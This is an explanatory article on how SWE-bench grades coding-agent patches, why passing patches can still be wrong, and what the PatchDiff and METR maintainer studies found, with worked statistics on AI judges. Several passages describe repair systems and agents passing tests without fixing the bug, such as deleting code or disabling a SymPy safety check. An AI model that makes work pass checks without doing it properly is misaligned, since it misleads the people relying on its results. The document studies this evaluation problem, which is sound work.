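# Human review of coding-agent patches that pass their tests, and whether AI judges catch the wrong ones

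## Why a patch that passes the tests can still be wrong

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, edit them and run commands in a software project. It produces a patch, which is a set of changes to the project's code. To measure how good an agent is, researchers usually take bugs that developers have already fixed in open-source projects, ask the agent to fix them again, and run the project's tests on each patch. The agent's resolution rate is the share of bugs for which its patch passes the tests.

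Tests check a program's behaviour in a limited number of cases, so a patch can pass them all and still be wrong in others. Developers who reviewed passing patches found that many left the problem partly unsolved, broke something else or were unfit to merge. Because this kind of review is slow and expensive, researchers have also asked language models to do it and measured how often the models agree with human reviewers.

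### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

Much of this work rests on one benchmark, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), and its offshoots. Its tasks come from GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. Users there report bugs or request features in issues, and developers respond with pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers merge if they approve. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

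For each task the agent receives the text of the issue and the repository, meaning the project's full code, as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests. Once the agent has handed in a patch, the grading program works through these steps:

1. It restores the repository to its state before the fix and installs the project.
2. It adds the tests that the developers wrote or changed for their own fix.
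3. It applies the agent's patch.
4. It runs the test files that the developers' pull request had touched and compares the results with two lists.

One list holds the fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. They check whether the agent has fixed the issue. The other holds the pass-to-pass tests, which passed both before and after the fix and check whether the agent has broken anything. A patch succeeds only if it passes every test on both lists, and a missing result counts as a failure. The median SWE-bench task has 51 pass-to-pass tests but only one fail-to-pass test, so the verdict on whether the agent fixed the bug often depends on a single test.

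SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks with the same grading rule. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the original tasks, with three developers per task. They rated two possible sources of unfairness to the agent: whether the issue was too vague and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. A severe rating from any of the three developers removed the task, and 68.3% of the tasks were discarded. Developers could report that tests were too easy to satisfy only in a free-form comment, and OpenAI added no tests, so the screening addressed overly strict tests far more than overly loose ones. OpenAI has since stopped using the benchmark, for reasons given in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, but most published reviews of agents' patches use it.

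### A small example

Suppose a project contains this function, which returns a person's initials:

```python
def initials(name):
    return "".join(word[0] for word in name.split(" "))
```

An issue reports that the function crashes on names with extra spaces. If someone types two spaces between "Ada" and "Lovelace", `split(" ")` produces an empty word between the two real ones, and an empty word has no first letter. The developers replace `split(" ")` with `split()`, which treats any run of spaces as one gap. Their fix is the reference patch (papers also call it the gold or oracle patch). The grading tests are these:

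```python
assert initials("Grace Hopper") == "GH"     # pass-to-pass
assert initials("Ada  Lovelace") == "AL"    # fail-to-pass
```

One agent turns each double space into a single space before splitting the name. Both tests pass, but the patch fixes only the example in the test. The code still crashes if the name has three spaces in a row, because they shrink only to two, or if it starts with a space.

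Another agent returns the first letter of the whole string and the first letter of the last word. Both tests pass again, and extra spaces between names no longer matter. However, "Ada King Lovelace", which used to give AKL, now gives AL. The project may have a test for three-part names, but if that test is in a file the developers' pull request did not touch, the benchmark never runs it. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) identified this gap in the real grading procedure in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*. Brand and Denain (2025) warned in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that undetected new bugs may inflate the reported scores.

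Conversely, an over-strict test can reject a correct patch. Suppose the developers decided, while discussing their pull request, that the function should also warn about untidy names, and wrote a test that looks for the words "extra spaces ignored". A patch that uses `split()` would return the right initials for every name but fail the test, because it lacks a warning that the issue never mentioned. OpenAI found a real example among the scikit-learn tasks in the original SWE-bench. The issue reported that a function ignored its `copy` argument, but the test required a deprecation warning in the exact wording that the developers had settled on in a discussion the agent could not read.

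Jimenez and colleagues had guarded against one form of this problem by excluding tasks whose tests call a function or class that the reference patch introduces, since no agent could guess the name. They did not exclude tasks whose tests require an exact message. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the underlying cause is that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, not to define what any valid solution must do.

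### Three standards for a good patch

The studies of agents' patches use the word "correct" for different things, and their numbers make sense only next to the standard behind them.

The lowest standard in common use is that a patch passes the grading tests. A program can check this in minutes, and resolution rates are based on this standard alone.

A stricter standard is that the patch behaves correctly, meaning it resolves the issue for all the inputs the issue covers and leaves other behaviour intact. A patch that passes the grading tests but fails this standard is wrong. Nobody can check for correct behaviour by running a fixed list of tests, so reviewers read the code, write further tests or compare the patch with the reference patch. The comparison helps but is not conclusive, because issues are often vague enough to allow several reasonable behaviours, and a patch that differs from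 the developers' choice may still do what the issue asked.

Maintainers ask for more than correct output before they merge. An agent could fix `initials` with forty lines that walk through the name character by character. Even if the result were right for every input, a maintainer would still send it back and ask for `split()`. The decision to merge also depends on readability, the project's conventions, the size of the change and the individual reviewer's judgement.

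The share of passing patches judged wrong depends heavily on the standard used. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of passing patches are incorrect, while METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would not merge roughly half. The two studies covered different agents, so the difference in standards may not explain the whole gap. Some authors also combine standards. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) counts a patch as valid if it addresses the underlying bug and would pass human code review, a definition that covers both correct behaviour and part of what a maintainer looks for. A patch that a maintainer would merge does not always meet the other standards, since an overly strict test can fail it.

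### Plausible and correct patches before language models

Researchers in automated program repair, who build systems that fix bugs without a programmer, met the same problem a decade ago. They call a patch that passes the tests "plausible", and only some plausible patches are correct. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the output of GenProg, a system that tried random edits until the tests passed. Its developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs, but some of the test scripts checked only that the program exited without an error code. With proper checks, 18 bugs had a plausible patch and 2 had a correct one. Nearly all the plausible patches amounted to deleting code. Often only the test that exposed the bug used the affected feature, so removing the feature made the failure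 go away. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, counted the candidate patches that two newer systems could generate. Plausible patches typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one, although the ratio fell to tens to one for the project with by far the largest test suite. These ratios do not carry over to today's agents, which read the issue and usually try to solve it. Later repair systems already did much better, with between 51% and 63% of plausible patches correct in three results that Shi and colleagues collect. But the explanation that Qi and colleagues gave still applies: developers write tests for other developers, who understand the program and want to fix it, and a test suite that is good enough for that purpose can be too weak to grade a system that aims only to pass the tests.

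### What a judge sees

In this literature, a judge is a language model asked whether a patch is correct. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 studies of such judges in software engineering. Under its general definition, a judge takes the item under evaluation, a set of criteria and, optionally, a reference solution, and returns a verdict, sometimes with an explanation. Two judges built on the same model can therefore face quite different tasks, as the double-space patch for `initials` shows.

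- With only the issue and the patch, the judge has to work out by reading that three spaces will still cause a crash.
- With the reference patch as well, it can notice that `split()` handles cases the agent's code does not. The risk is that it marks down a sound patch for being different.
- With a rubric, a list of requirements for that particular bug, it can check the patch against a line such as "handles any number of spaces, anywhere in the name". Somebody has to write that line.
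- With the results of the grading tests, it learns nothing that separates wrong patches from correct ones, because every patch under review has passed. The results may nevertheless make it readier to accept.
- With a working copy of the repository, it can call the function with three spaces and watch it crash.

He et al. cite an experiment in which a judge had to tell correct Python solutions from incorrect ones. Giving the judge a tool for executing code raised its agreement with the true answers from below 42% to about 72%.

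### Measuring a judge's errors

Suppose reviewers examine 100 patches that passed the tests and find 85 correct and 15 wrong. An AI judge then gives its own verdict on each patch.

| | Correct patches | Wrong patches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Judge rejects | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong patches that the judge accepts (10 of 15, or 67%). The false rejection rate is the share of correct patches that it rejects (5 of 85, or 6%). Precision is the share of accepted patches that are correct (80 of 90, or 89%), which is only four percentage points higher than if the judge accepted every patch. Many papers also report recall, the share of correct patches that the judge accepts (80 of 85, or 94%). Some papers instead treat wrong patches as the thing to detect, which gives this judge a precision of 50% and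 a recall of 33%, so it is worth checking which definition a paper uses.

Judge and reviewers agree on 85 of the 100 patches. Much of that agreement would arise by luck, since both say "correct" most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement to expect if the two raters kept their overall habits but paired their verdicts at random. The judge accepts 90% of patches and the reviewers accept 85%, so by chance both would accept 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 of them and both would reject 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015. Pₑ is therefore 0.78, and kappa is 0.07 / 0.22, or about 0.32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance; by a common rule of thumb, values above 0.6 are high and values below 0.4 are poor.

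The four numbers in the table come from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014), which used them for two unnamed raters. In a companion table where the two verdicts are about equally common, the same 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. In another, agreement is 90% and kappa is −0.05. If that table described patches, the judge would reject five patches, all of them correct, and accept all five wrong ones. The effect also appears in real data. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three people classified 57 clinical trials. On a question where nearly every trial fell into one category, their agreement was 84% and kappa was 0.04.

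For patch review, kappa's low value seems more accurate than the alternatives both papers recommend, which stay close to the raw agreement, although statisticians often treat the low value as a defect of kappa. The alternatives give the judge in the table a score of just over 0.8, even though it misses two out of three of the wrong patches it is meant to catch.

However, kappa, precision and raw agreement all change with the proportion of wrong patches. If half the patches are wrong, the same judge, with the same false acceptance and false rejection rates, drops from 89% to 59% in precision and from 85% to 64% in agreement with the reviewers, even though it is no worse at reading code. Those two error rates don't depend on the proportion of wrong patches, so they are safer to compare between studies, provided that the wrong patches in each study are about equally hard to spot.

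## Comparing passing patches with the developers' own fixes: the PatchDiff study

In 2024 the researchers behind a project called SWE-Bench+ took 251 patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests and compared each one by hand with the developers' pull request. All the patches came from SWE-agent running on GPT-4, the top system on the leaderboard at the time. They reported in *Revisiting SWE-Bench* that 31.08% of the patches had passed because of weak tests. In another 32.67% the solution had leaked, meaning that the issue or the comments below it already contained the fix. (A later thesis from the same project gives different figures; these come from the original study.)

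The researchers excluded both groups, which cut the agent's resolution rate from 12.47% to 3.97%. The lower rate is somewhat too low. A rate of 12.47% on 2,294 tasks means 286 passing patches, 35 more than the researchers inspected, and the rate falls to 3.97% only if those 35 count as failures. A leaked fix can also be correct, so only the 31% bears on whether passing patches are wrong. That figure comes from one agent, on tasks that nobody had yet screened for quality, and depends on readers' opinions of the code.

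Wang and colleagues, who presented their study at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026, improved on all three points. They used the screened tasks of SWE-bench Verified, examined patches from three agents, and looked for a failing test to back up each suspicion before a person judged the patch. They chose CodeStory, Learn-by-Interact and OpenHands because the agents' developers had published code or technical reports. Together the three agents had produced 877 passing patches, at most one per agent and task.

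### Running all the developers' tests

Wang and colleagues first ran every test file in the repository, not only the ones the benchmark uses, once with the agent's patch and once with the reference patch. They looked for tests that passed with the reference patch but failed with the agent's. They repeated each of these tests 20 times with the reference patch to remove flaky tests, which pass or fail at random. They also ignored tests that check only coding conventions, such as a test for trailing spaces.

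Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed at least one of the remaining tests. One of these patches was meant to make Django, a web framework, save session data in an older format when a certain setting is on. It passed the grading tests but failed a test of Django's existing decoder for that format, apparently because the decoder could not read what the new code wrote. That test was in a file the developers had not changed.

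This is the study's most reliable result. The extra tests existed before the fix, and the developers' own patch passes them, so a failure nearly always means that the agent broke something that used to work. Wang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks run all developer tests by default, except those about conventions. Doing so would have lowered the three agents' resolution rates by 4.5 percentage points on average.

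### How PatchDiff looks for differences

To find wrong patches that pass even the full set of developer tests, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which starts from a simple observation: if the reference patch is right and the agent's patch is wrong, the two must behave differently on some input. PatchDiff uses a language model to search for that input. It skips patches that match the reference patch in everything but comments, and handles the rest in five steps:

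1. It runs the project's tests and records call traces. A call trace is the chain of function calls that leads from a test to a function that one of the patches changed.
2. It takes the first function in each chain that is not itself test code and makes it a target function. Developers call these functions directly in their tests, so they usually have definite expectations of them. If there are more than ten, PatchDiff keeps the ten with the shortest chains, where a model can most easily work out the effect of a change.
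3. For each target function, it gives the model both patches, the relevant code and two sample call traces. The model first reasons about how the patches differ and then writes a test file that should pass under one patch and fail under the other. It makes ten attempts.
4. If an attempt does not separate the patches and some of its tests fail under both, the model sees the results and repairs the tests so that they pass under the reference patch. It gets two rounds of repair.
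5. PatchDiff discards tests that exercise anything other than the target function and runs the others 20 times under each patch. It keeps a test that passes all 20 times under one patch and fails at least once under the other.

For the double-space patch to `initials`, a name with three spaces in a row would make a suitable test.

A test that fails at random in one run out of twenty, whichever patch is in place, would get through the last filter almost half the time. But the researchers later examined a sample of the results by hand and reported no random failures among them, so this probably did not affect many patches.

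PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Wang and colleagues call these patches "suspicious", meaning only that at least one test gives different results for the patch and the reference patch. SWE-Bench+ had used the same word for patches that looked wrong to a reader.

| | CodeStory | Learn-by-Interact | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing patches | 311 | 301 | 265 |
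| Fail another developer test | 26 | 23 | 19 |
| Differ from the reference patch under PatchDiff | 91 | 97 | 72 |
| Reported resolution rate | 62.2% | 60.2% | 53.0% |
| Rate without patches that fail another developer test | 57.0% | 55.6% | 49.2% |
| Rate without patches that differ from the reference patch | 44.0% | 40.8% | 38.6% |

The scores in the last row are far too low as estimates of what the agents can do, because they exclude every patch with a known difference, and many differences are harmless. But excluding those patches lowers some agents' scores more than others. Learn-by-Interact leads OpenHands by 7.2 points on the official score, but by only 2.2 points in the last row.

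For 215 of the 260 patches with differences, the developers' tests had found nothing wrong. Wang and colleagues also tried two existing test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on the 133 patches whose projects used a recent enough version of Python. PatchDiff distinguished 56 of these patches from the reference patch, and the other tools distinguished none. The comparison was uneven, however. Pynguin crashed so often that it produced tests for only 3 patches, and CoverUp, which could not set up the databases that Django needs, produced tests for 40. Both tools are also designed to cover as much code as possible, not to tell two patches apart.

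### An example: Point2D in SymPy

One of the patches PatchDiff exposed was CodeStory's fix for a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics (task sympy-22714). SymPy normally simplifies expressions as soon as they are created, but users can turn this off with `evaluate(False)`. According to the issue, creating the point (1, 2) with evaluation off crashed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", even though neither coordinate is imaginary.

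The message comes from a safety check, which in simplified form looks like this:

```python
if any(im(a) for a in coords):
    raise ValueError(...)
```

The function `im(a)` returns the imaginary part of a coordinate. For a real number this is 0, which Python treats as false, so the check lets the point through. With evaluation off, SymPy returns an unevaluated expression instead. Python treats that expression as true, so the check raises an error for every point.

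CodeStory's patch runs the check only when evaluation is on:

```python
if evaluate:
    if any(im(a) for a in coords):
        raise ValueError(...)
```

The developers kept the check and corrected the condition:

```python
if any(im(a).is_zero is False for a in coords):
    raise ValueError(...)
```

Now the code raises an error only if SymPy can tell that the imaginary part is not zero.

Both patches stop the crash in the issue, and both pass the grading tests. PatchDiff's test tries to create a point whose first coordinate is the imaginary unit, with evaluation off. SymPy correctly rejects this point with the developers' patch but creates it with CodeStory's, which disables the check instead of correcting it.

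Wang and colleagues point out how hard this is to see by reading the patches. Each is only a line or two long, and neither shows that `im` behaves oddly when evaluation is off. To understand the bug, a reviewer has to find the definitions of `im` and `is_zero` elsewhere in the project. The test makes the fault obvious, and the benchmark can reuse it on the next agent's patch, whereas a reviewer would have to start again.

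### What the inspection found

A patch can differ from the reference patch without being wrong, so Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of 77 of the 260 patches. The first author read the issue, looked at the results of the developers' tests and PatchDiff's tests, and compared the agent's code with the developers'. A patch counted as correct if it did what the issue asked without introducing errors. The first author discussed ambiguous cases with another author until they agreed.

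The study gives no figure for rater agreement, and this procedure could not have produced one. Cohen's kappa needs two people who label the same patches independently, and here the second person saw only the difficult cases, in conversation with the first. The labels also come from the people who built PatchDiff, which looks more useful the more wrong patches it finds. Two things reduce that worry. Each patch in the sample comes with a test that anyone can run, and the researchers were evidently reluctant to condemn a patch:

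| Verdict | Patches | Share of the 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly incorrect | 22 | 28.6% |
| Correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Undecided | 51 | 66.2% |

Half of the 22 incorrect patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else, as the Point2D patch did. Another 6 were partial fixes. In the machine-learning library scikit-learn, for example, a clustering method crashed when the user set one of its parameters to a fraction, and after the agent's fix it still crashed for some fractions. Three patches added a needless change to a good fix. One of these, in Django, repeated a line of code and so put the same item into a list twice. The last 2 contained programming errors. One referred to an undefined exception type but passed its tests because none of them ran the faulty line.

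Running all the developers' tests would have caught 11 of the 22. The other 11 had passed every test in the project.

Wang and colleagues also sorted the 77 patches by how they differed from the developers' fix. In 36, the agent and the developers changed the same behaviour in different ways. In 21, the agent added something that the developers' fix lacked, and in only 4 it left something out. The other 16 had no change in common with the developers' fix. The researchers suggest treating extra changes as a warning sign, since they caused the errors in 8 of the 22 incorrect patches. The sign is weak, though, because patches with extra changes made up 36% of the incorrect patches, compared with 27% of all 77.

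By far the largest group is the undecided cases, where the two patches behave differently on a detail that the issue does not mention. In the `initials` example, suppose PatchDiff tries a name with a tab between "Ada" and "Lovelace". The developers' `split()` treats a tab like a space and returns AL, while the double-space patch returns A, as the original function did. The issue mentioned only extra spaces, so it doesn't establish which answer is right.

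In a real case from matplotlib, a plotting library, saving a figure to a file crashed because its canvas attribute could not be saved. The agent's patch sets the canvas to nothing when it saves the figure and leaves it that way after loading, which is a common solution. With the developers' patch, the canvas is available again after loading. The only request in the issue was to stop the crash. Someone who works on matplotlib might know immediately whether users need the canvas, but the researchers could consult only the issue and the repository.

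The issue text surprisingly often left it unclear whether a patch was correct, even though OpenAI had hired developers to screen these tasks for clear issues. The sample contains only patches that behave differently from the reference patch, and such differences are most likely where the issue is vague, so the 66% can't be taken as the share of vague issues in SWE-bench Verified. The undecided cases would make up about one in five of all 877 passing patches when scaled up from the sample.

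### From 22 patches to 11%

The study's headline estimate is that about 97 of the 877 patches, or 11%, are incorrect. If the other suspicious patches are like the 77 in the sample, 28.6% of the 260 are incorrect, or about 74. The developers' tests exposed another 23 incorrect patches for which PatchDiff found no difference.

Wang and colleagues multiply the 11.0% by the three agents' average resolution rate, 58.5%, and find that the agents' scores are on average 6.4 percentage points too high. The introduction and results give this number, but the abstract and the paper's entry in the conference programme give 6.2. No calculation in the study leads to 6.2, so 6.4 is the better number to cite, although the difference is too small to matter.

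Sampling error matters more. The researchers report a margin of error of 9.39 percentage points at 95% confidence for a sample of 77 patches. Between 19% and 38% of suspicious patches could therefore be incorrect, and about 8% to 14% of all passing patches.

The estimate can also make better use of the developers' tests, which had already shown 68 patches to be wrong. Only the 215 suspicious patches that passed those tests need extrapolation. Of the 66 such patches in the sample, 11 were incorrect. Applying that rate to all 215 gives about 36 incorrect patches, which brings the total to 104, or just under 12%, close to the published figure. Roughly two-thirds of these estimated errors are failures of existing tests and do not depend on the authors' judgement.

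### Why the true share is probably higher

The 11% figure counts every undecided patch as correct. Counting them all as wrong would give 31%. Neither extreme is likely, but the gap between them is much wider than the margin of error. A larger sample would not close it, because somebody would still have to decide what the software should do in each case.

PatchDiff also misses errors, flagging only 45 of the 68 patches that the developers' tests had shown to be wrong. If it misses the same proportion, about a third, of the faults that no developer test catches, the share of incorrect patches rises to about 14%, still counting every undecided patch as correct. The real miss rate for those faults may well be higher, because a fault that escapes a whole test suite is likely to be harder to trigger. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the tests, was a small, cheap model even in 2024, and Wang and colleagues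 acknowledge choosing it partly to save money.

Using the reference patch as the standard causes errors in both directions. If the agent and the developers made the same mistake, their patches behave alike and PatchDiff finds no difference. If the developers made a mistake that the agent avoided, PatchDiff flags the agent's patch even though it is better. One of the study's examples seems to show this second error. A SymPy function that writes out tuples, Python's fixed lists of values, omitted the comma that Python requires after a single item, as in `(1,)`. The developers' fix adds a comma to every tuple, while Learn-by-Interact's patch leaves empty tuples alone. The reference patch would therefore write an empty tuple as `(,)`, which is not valid Python, while the agent's patch would write `()`.

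The inspection is supposed to catch these cases, and it found 4 patches correct. Two of them differed from the reference patch only because the developers had also changed something unrelated to the issue. For the other 2, PatchDiff's test used an input that the function was never meant to accept. So the reference patch is mainly used to select patches for inspection, and the issue is used to judge whether they are correct. This protects agents from unfair rejection better than it protects the benchmark from mistakes that an agent's patch shares with the reference patch.

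It is less clear how far the 11% applies to newer agents. The three agents in the study solved between 53% and 62% of the tasks, and Wang and colleagues say the issues behind the passing patches were probably not very complex. Better models may make fewer careless errors on such tasks, but they also pass the tests on harder ones, where a fix affects more of the program and could more easily contain a fault that the tests miss. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which adds stronger tests to the benchmark, puts the share of wrong patches at about one in five, so there is little reason to think that the problem is limited to the agents of 2024.

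## Project maintainers review SWE-bench patches: the METR study

Wang and colleagues left most of the patches they inspected undecided, because neither the issue nor the code showed what the project's developers would have wanted. A project's maintainers should know this. In a March 2026 study by METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed agents' patches as though deciding whether to merge them. They rejected more than half of the patches that had passed the tests. But they also rejected about a third of the human-written patches that the same projects had already merged, so the result depends heavily on how METR allows for strict or inconsistent reviewing.

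### A trial with 18 tasks

METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers a smaller study prompted by two findings that seemed to conflict. In early 2025, METR had found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools, although the best models of the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. To see what the tests didn't measure, METR gave 18 issues from the developer experiment to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' own developers had needed 1.3 hours per issue on average.

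The agent passed all the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers then read one patch for each of 15 issues and judged that none was ready to merge. But only 4 of the 15 had passed the tests, which is too few to estimate the percentage of passing patches that are ready to merge. Even if half of all passing patches were ready, a sample of four would contain no mergeable patches about one time in 16.

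All 4 passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, 3 had poor or missing documentation, 3 broke formatting or typing rules, and 2 had other code quality problems. Only 1 had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes per patch to make them mergeable.

One published review covers a function that extracts part of a text without splitting characters such as a family emoji, which computers store as several joined symbols. The agent's version passed all 26 of the developers' test cases, and the reviewer considered it functionally identical to the human version. But it was longer, checked its inputs unnecessarily, and didn't use the library's existing function for counting such characters. Its tests and documentation were also weak. Fixing these problems would take an estimated 15 minutes.

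Another review shows why METR later turned to maintainers. The task was to write `forEach`, which calls a function once for every element of a list. The agent's version returns the list, while the human version returns nothing. The agent's version also skips empty slots in the list, which the human version doesn't. The issue doesn't settle either point, the tests don't cover them, and the reviewer was unsure which behaviour was right. The patch therefore counted as functionally sound, but it failed on its tests, documentation and formatting. A stdlib-js maintainer could probably have settled both questions immediately.

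### How the maintainers worked

For the 2026 study, METR used cold emails to recruit two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing framework). These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the agents resolved those 95 at rates close to their rates on the whole benchmark. The tasks are small, and the reference patches in the sample change about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 study.

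The patches came from benchmark runs by the research group Epoch AI, using four Claude models and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. METR mixed in 47 of the 95 reference patches, chosen at random.

Each maintainer reviewed the patches on GitHub, in a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. METR told them that some patches were written by people, but not which ones. It removed debugging files left by agents and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the most common fault in the 2025 trial, because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated the patch's progress towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

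Several models attempted the same issue, so a maintainer might see it many times. METR spread these patches over separate rounds and found that the verdicts did not become harsher or milder as the rounds went on. Only one maintainer judged each patch, even in scikit-learn, where METR divided the patches between two people. The study therefore cannot show how often two maintainers would agree, and its only measure of inconsistency is how maintainers judged the human patches.

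### The adjustment for strict reviewing

Averaged over the five models, the share of tasks on which a maintainer would merge the agent's patch was 34.9 percentage points lower than the share on which the patch passed the tests. METR's headline figure is smaller, 24.2 points, because it adjusts for maintainers accepting only 68% of the human patches.

METR treats that 68% as a full score and divides the agents' merge rates by it. If maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of tasks, the model's adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because every reference patch passes the tests.

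The adjustment is needed because code review is partly a matter of taste. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or higher. Many of their rejections must therefore have been about details. An agent shouldn't lose marks for missing a standard that the projects' own developers could not meet either.

Dividing by 68% corrects for maintainers who reject good patches, but not for those who accept bad ones. The human patches can't show how often maintainers accept bad patches, because all of them had already been good enough for the project to merge.

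### Where "roughly half" comes from

METR summarises its result as roughly half of passing patches being unfit to merge. The 24.2 points are something else, a difference between two shares of all tasks, including those where the agent failed the tests. The following calculation, which is not METR's own, connects the two figures:

1. Five models attempted 95 tasks each, which makes 475 attempts. Of these, 265 passed the tests, or 55.8%.
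2. Subtracting the unadjusted gap of 34.9 points leaves 20.9% of attempts, or about 99 patches, that a maintainer would merge.
3. These 99 are 37% of the 265 passing patches.
4. Dividing 37% by 68% gives 55%.

About 45% of passing patches thus fall short after the adjustment, and 63% before it. The result is approximate, partly because METR excluded about 2% of Epoch AI's patches as corrupted. Working backwards from the two published gaps gives an adjusted share of 42%. "Roughly half" is a fair, if slightly high, description of either adjusted figure.

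Some coverage mixed adjusted and unadjusted figures. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) gave the unadjusted rejection rate, which was between half and two-thirds depending on the model, but the adjusted gap of 24.2 points.

The 68% itself rests on only 47 patches, of which the maintainers accepted 32. For a sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%. METR states that its error margins leave this uncertainty out. Putting it back in changes the result considerably:

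| Share of human patches accepted | Passing agent patches fit to merge, adjusted | Passing agent patches that fall short |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 69% | 31% |
| 68% (observed) | 55% | 45% |
| 80% | 47% | 53% |

Across this range, the gap of 24.2 points could be as small as about 16 or as large as about 29. It would disappear only if the true acceptance rate for human patches were as low as the agents' 37%, which is far outside the interval. The study is therefore good evidence that maintainers accept agents' passing patches less often than human ones, but weaker evidence of how much less often.

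Lenient mistakes would lower the estimated share of patches that are fit to merge. If maintainers accepted one in ten unfit patches, the estimate would be (37 − 10) / (68 − 10), or about 47%, instead of 55%.

METR also repeated the analysis with a lower standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to mergeable. It describes the result as very similar, with scores again roughly halved, but the figures in its appendix suggest a smaller drop. The unadjusted gap there is 23.8 points, which by the same calculation means 57% of passing patches meet the lower standard. About 85% of human patches meet it, and adjusting for that raises the share to about two-thirds. If these figures are right, many of the patches in the half that maintainers would not merge are nearly ready.

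### Broken code and untidy code

METR gave the maintainers three possible reasons for rejecting a patch. "Core functionality" means the patch does not resolve the issue or contains bugs. "Breaks other code" means it damages unrelated code. "Code quality" covers wordy code, poor style and failure to follow the project's conventions, none of which makes a patch wrong.

METR describes how the mix changed from model to model:

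- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches also had faults in their core function.
- Claude Opus 4 gained little in patches that maintainers would merge. Many of its attempts moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality.
- GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models in code quality.

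Some patches passed the tests despite functional errors. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to such errors. Since that is only part of the rejections, the share of patches that the maintainers found to be wrong is smaller than the "roughly half" they rejected.

Simon Ritter, deputy chief technical officer at the Java company Azul, noticed that maintainers rarely rejected patches for breaking other code in the project. He told LeadDev that passing patches therefore seem to work for the project as a whole. But such damage can be hard to see without running the code, as with the Point2D patch. METR's maintainers could not run the project's tests, and they knew that the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. They may have missed such damage or recorded it as a fault in the core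 function.

Ritter also regards judgments of code quality as largely the maintainer's opinion. Maintainers rejected a third of the human patches, which partly supports his view. But the same maintainers rejected almost two-thirds of the agents' patches. Taste alone doesn't explain the difference unless maintainers particularly dislike the agents' style, and a project also has practical reasons to care about style.

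### Conditions that may have affected the verdicts

Most projects use continuous integration, which runs automatic checks on every pull request. METR could not keep these checks working in old copies of the projects, so the maintainers reviewed the patches without test results or formatting checks. In everyday work, the checks often lead authors to fix formatting errors before a maintainer looks at the code. Some of the rejections for code quality may therefore be for faults that a reviewer would normally never see.

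More important, the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas the human patches were the versions that the projects finally merged, most of them revised after a reviewer had commented. METR stresses this difference and does not claim that the agents cannot satisfy a maintainer. It thinks better instructions would probably solve many of the problems with style and project conventions.

Hiding the source of the patches matters because reviewers are warier of code they know is AI-written. In a survey covered in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 79.5% of reviewers said they would be likely to accept a routine addition of tests from a human author without further explanation if it had passed the automatic checks, compared with 61.5% for the same change by an AI. The difference was largest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing its behaviour), where 146 respondents rated the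 AI's revision lower than the human one and 21 rated it higher. The survey recorded stated intentions rather than observed decisions, but the results suggest what might happen if a reviewer guessed who wrote a patch.

METR acknowledges that its maintainers may have guessed which patches were written by AI. AI-written code has recognisable patterns, and a maintainer might remember a patch that the project had merged. Both would widen the gap, because a reviewer may be harsher on a patch they recognise as an agent's and more lenient on one they recognise as already merged. Leniency towards merged patches raises the human baseline, which lowers the agents' adjusted scores.

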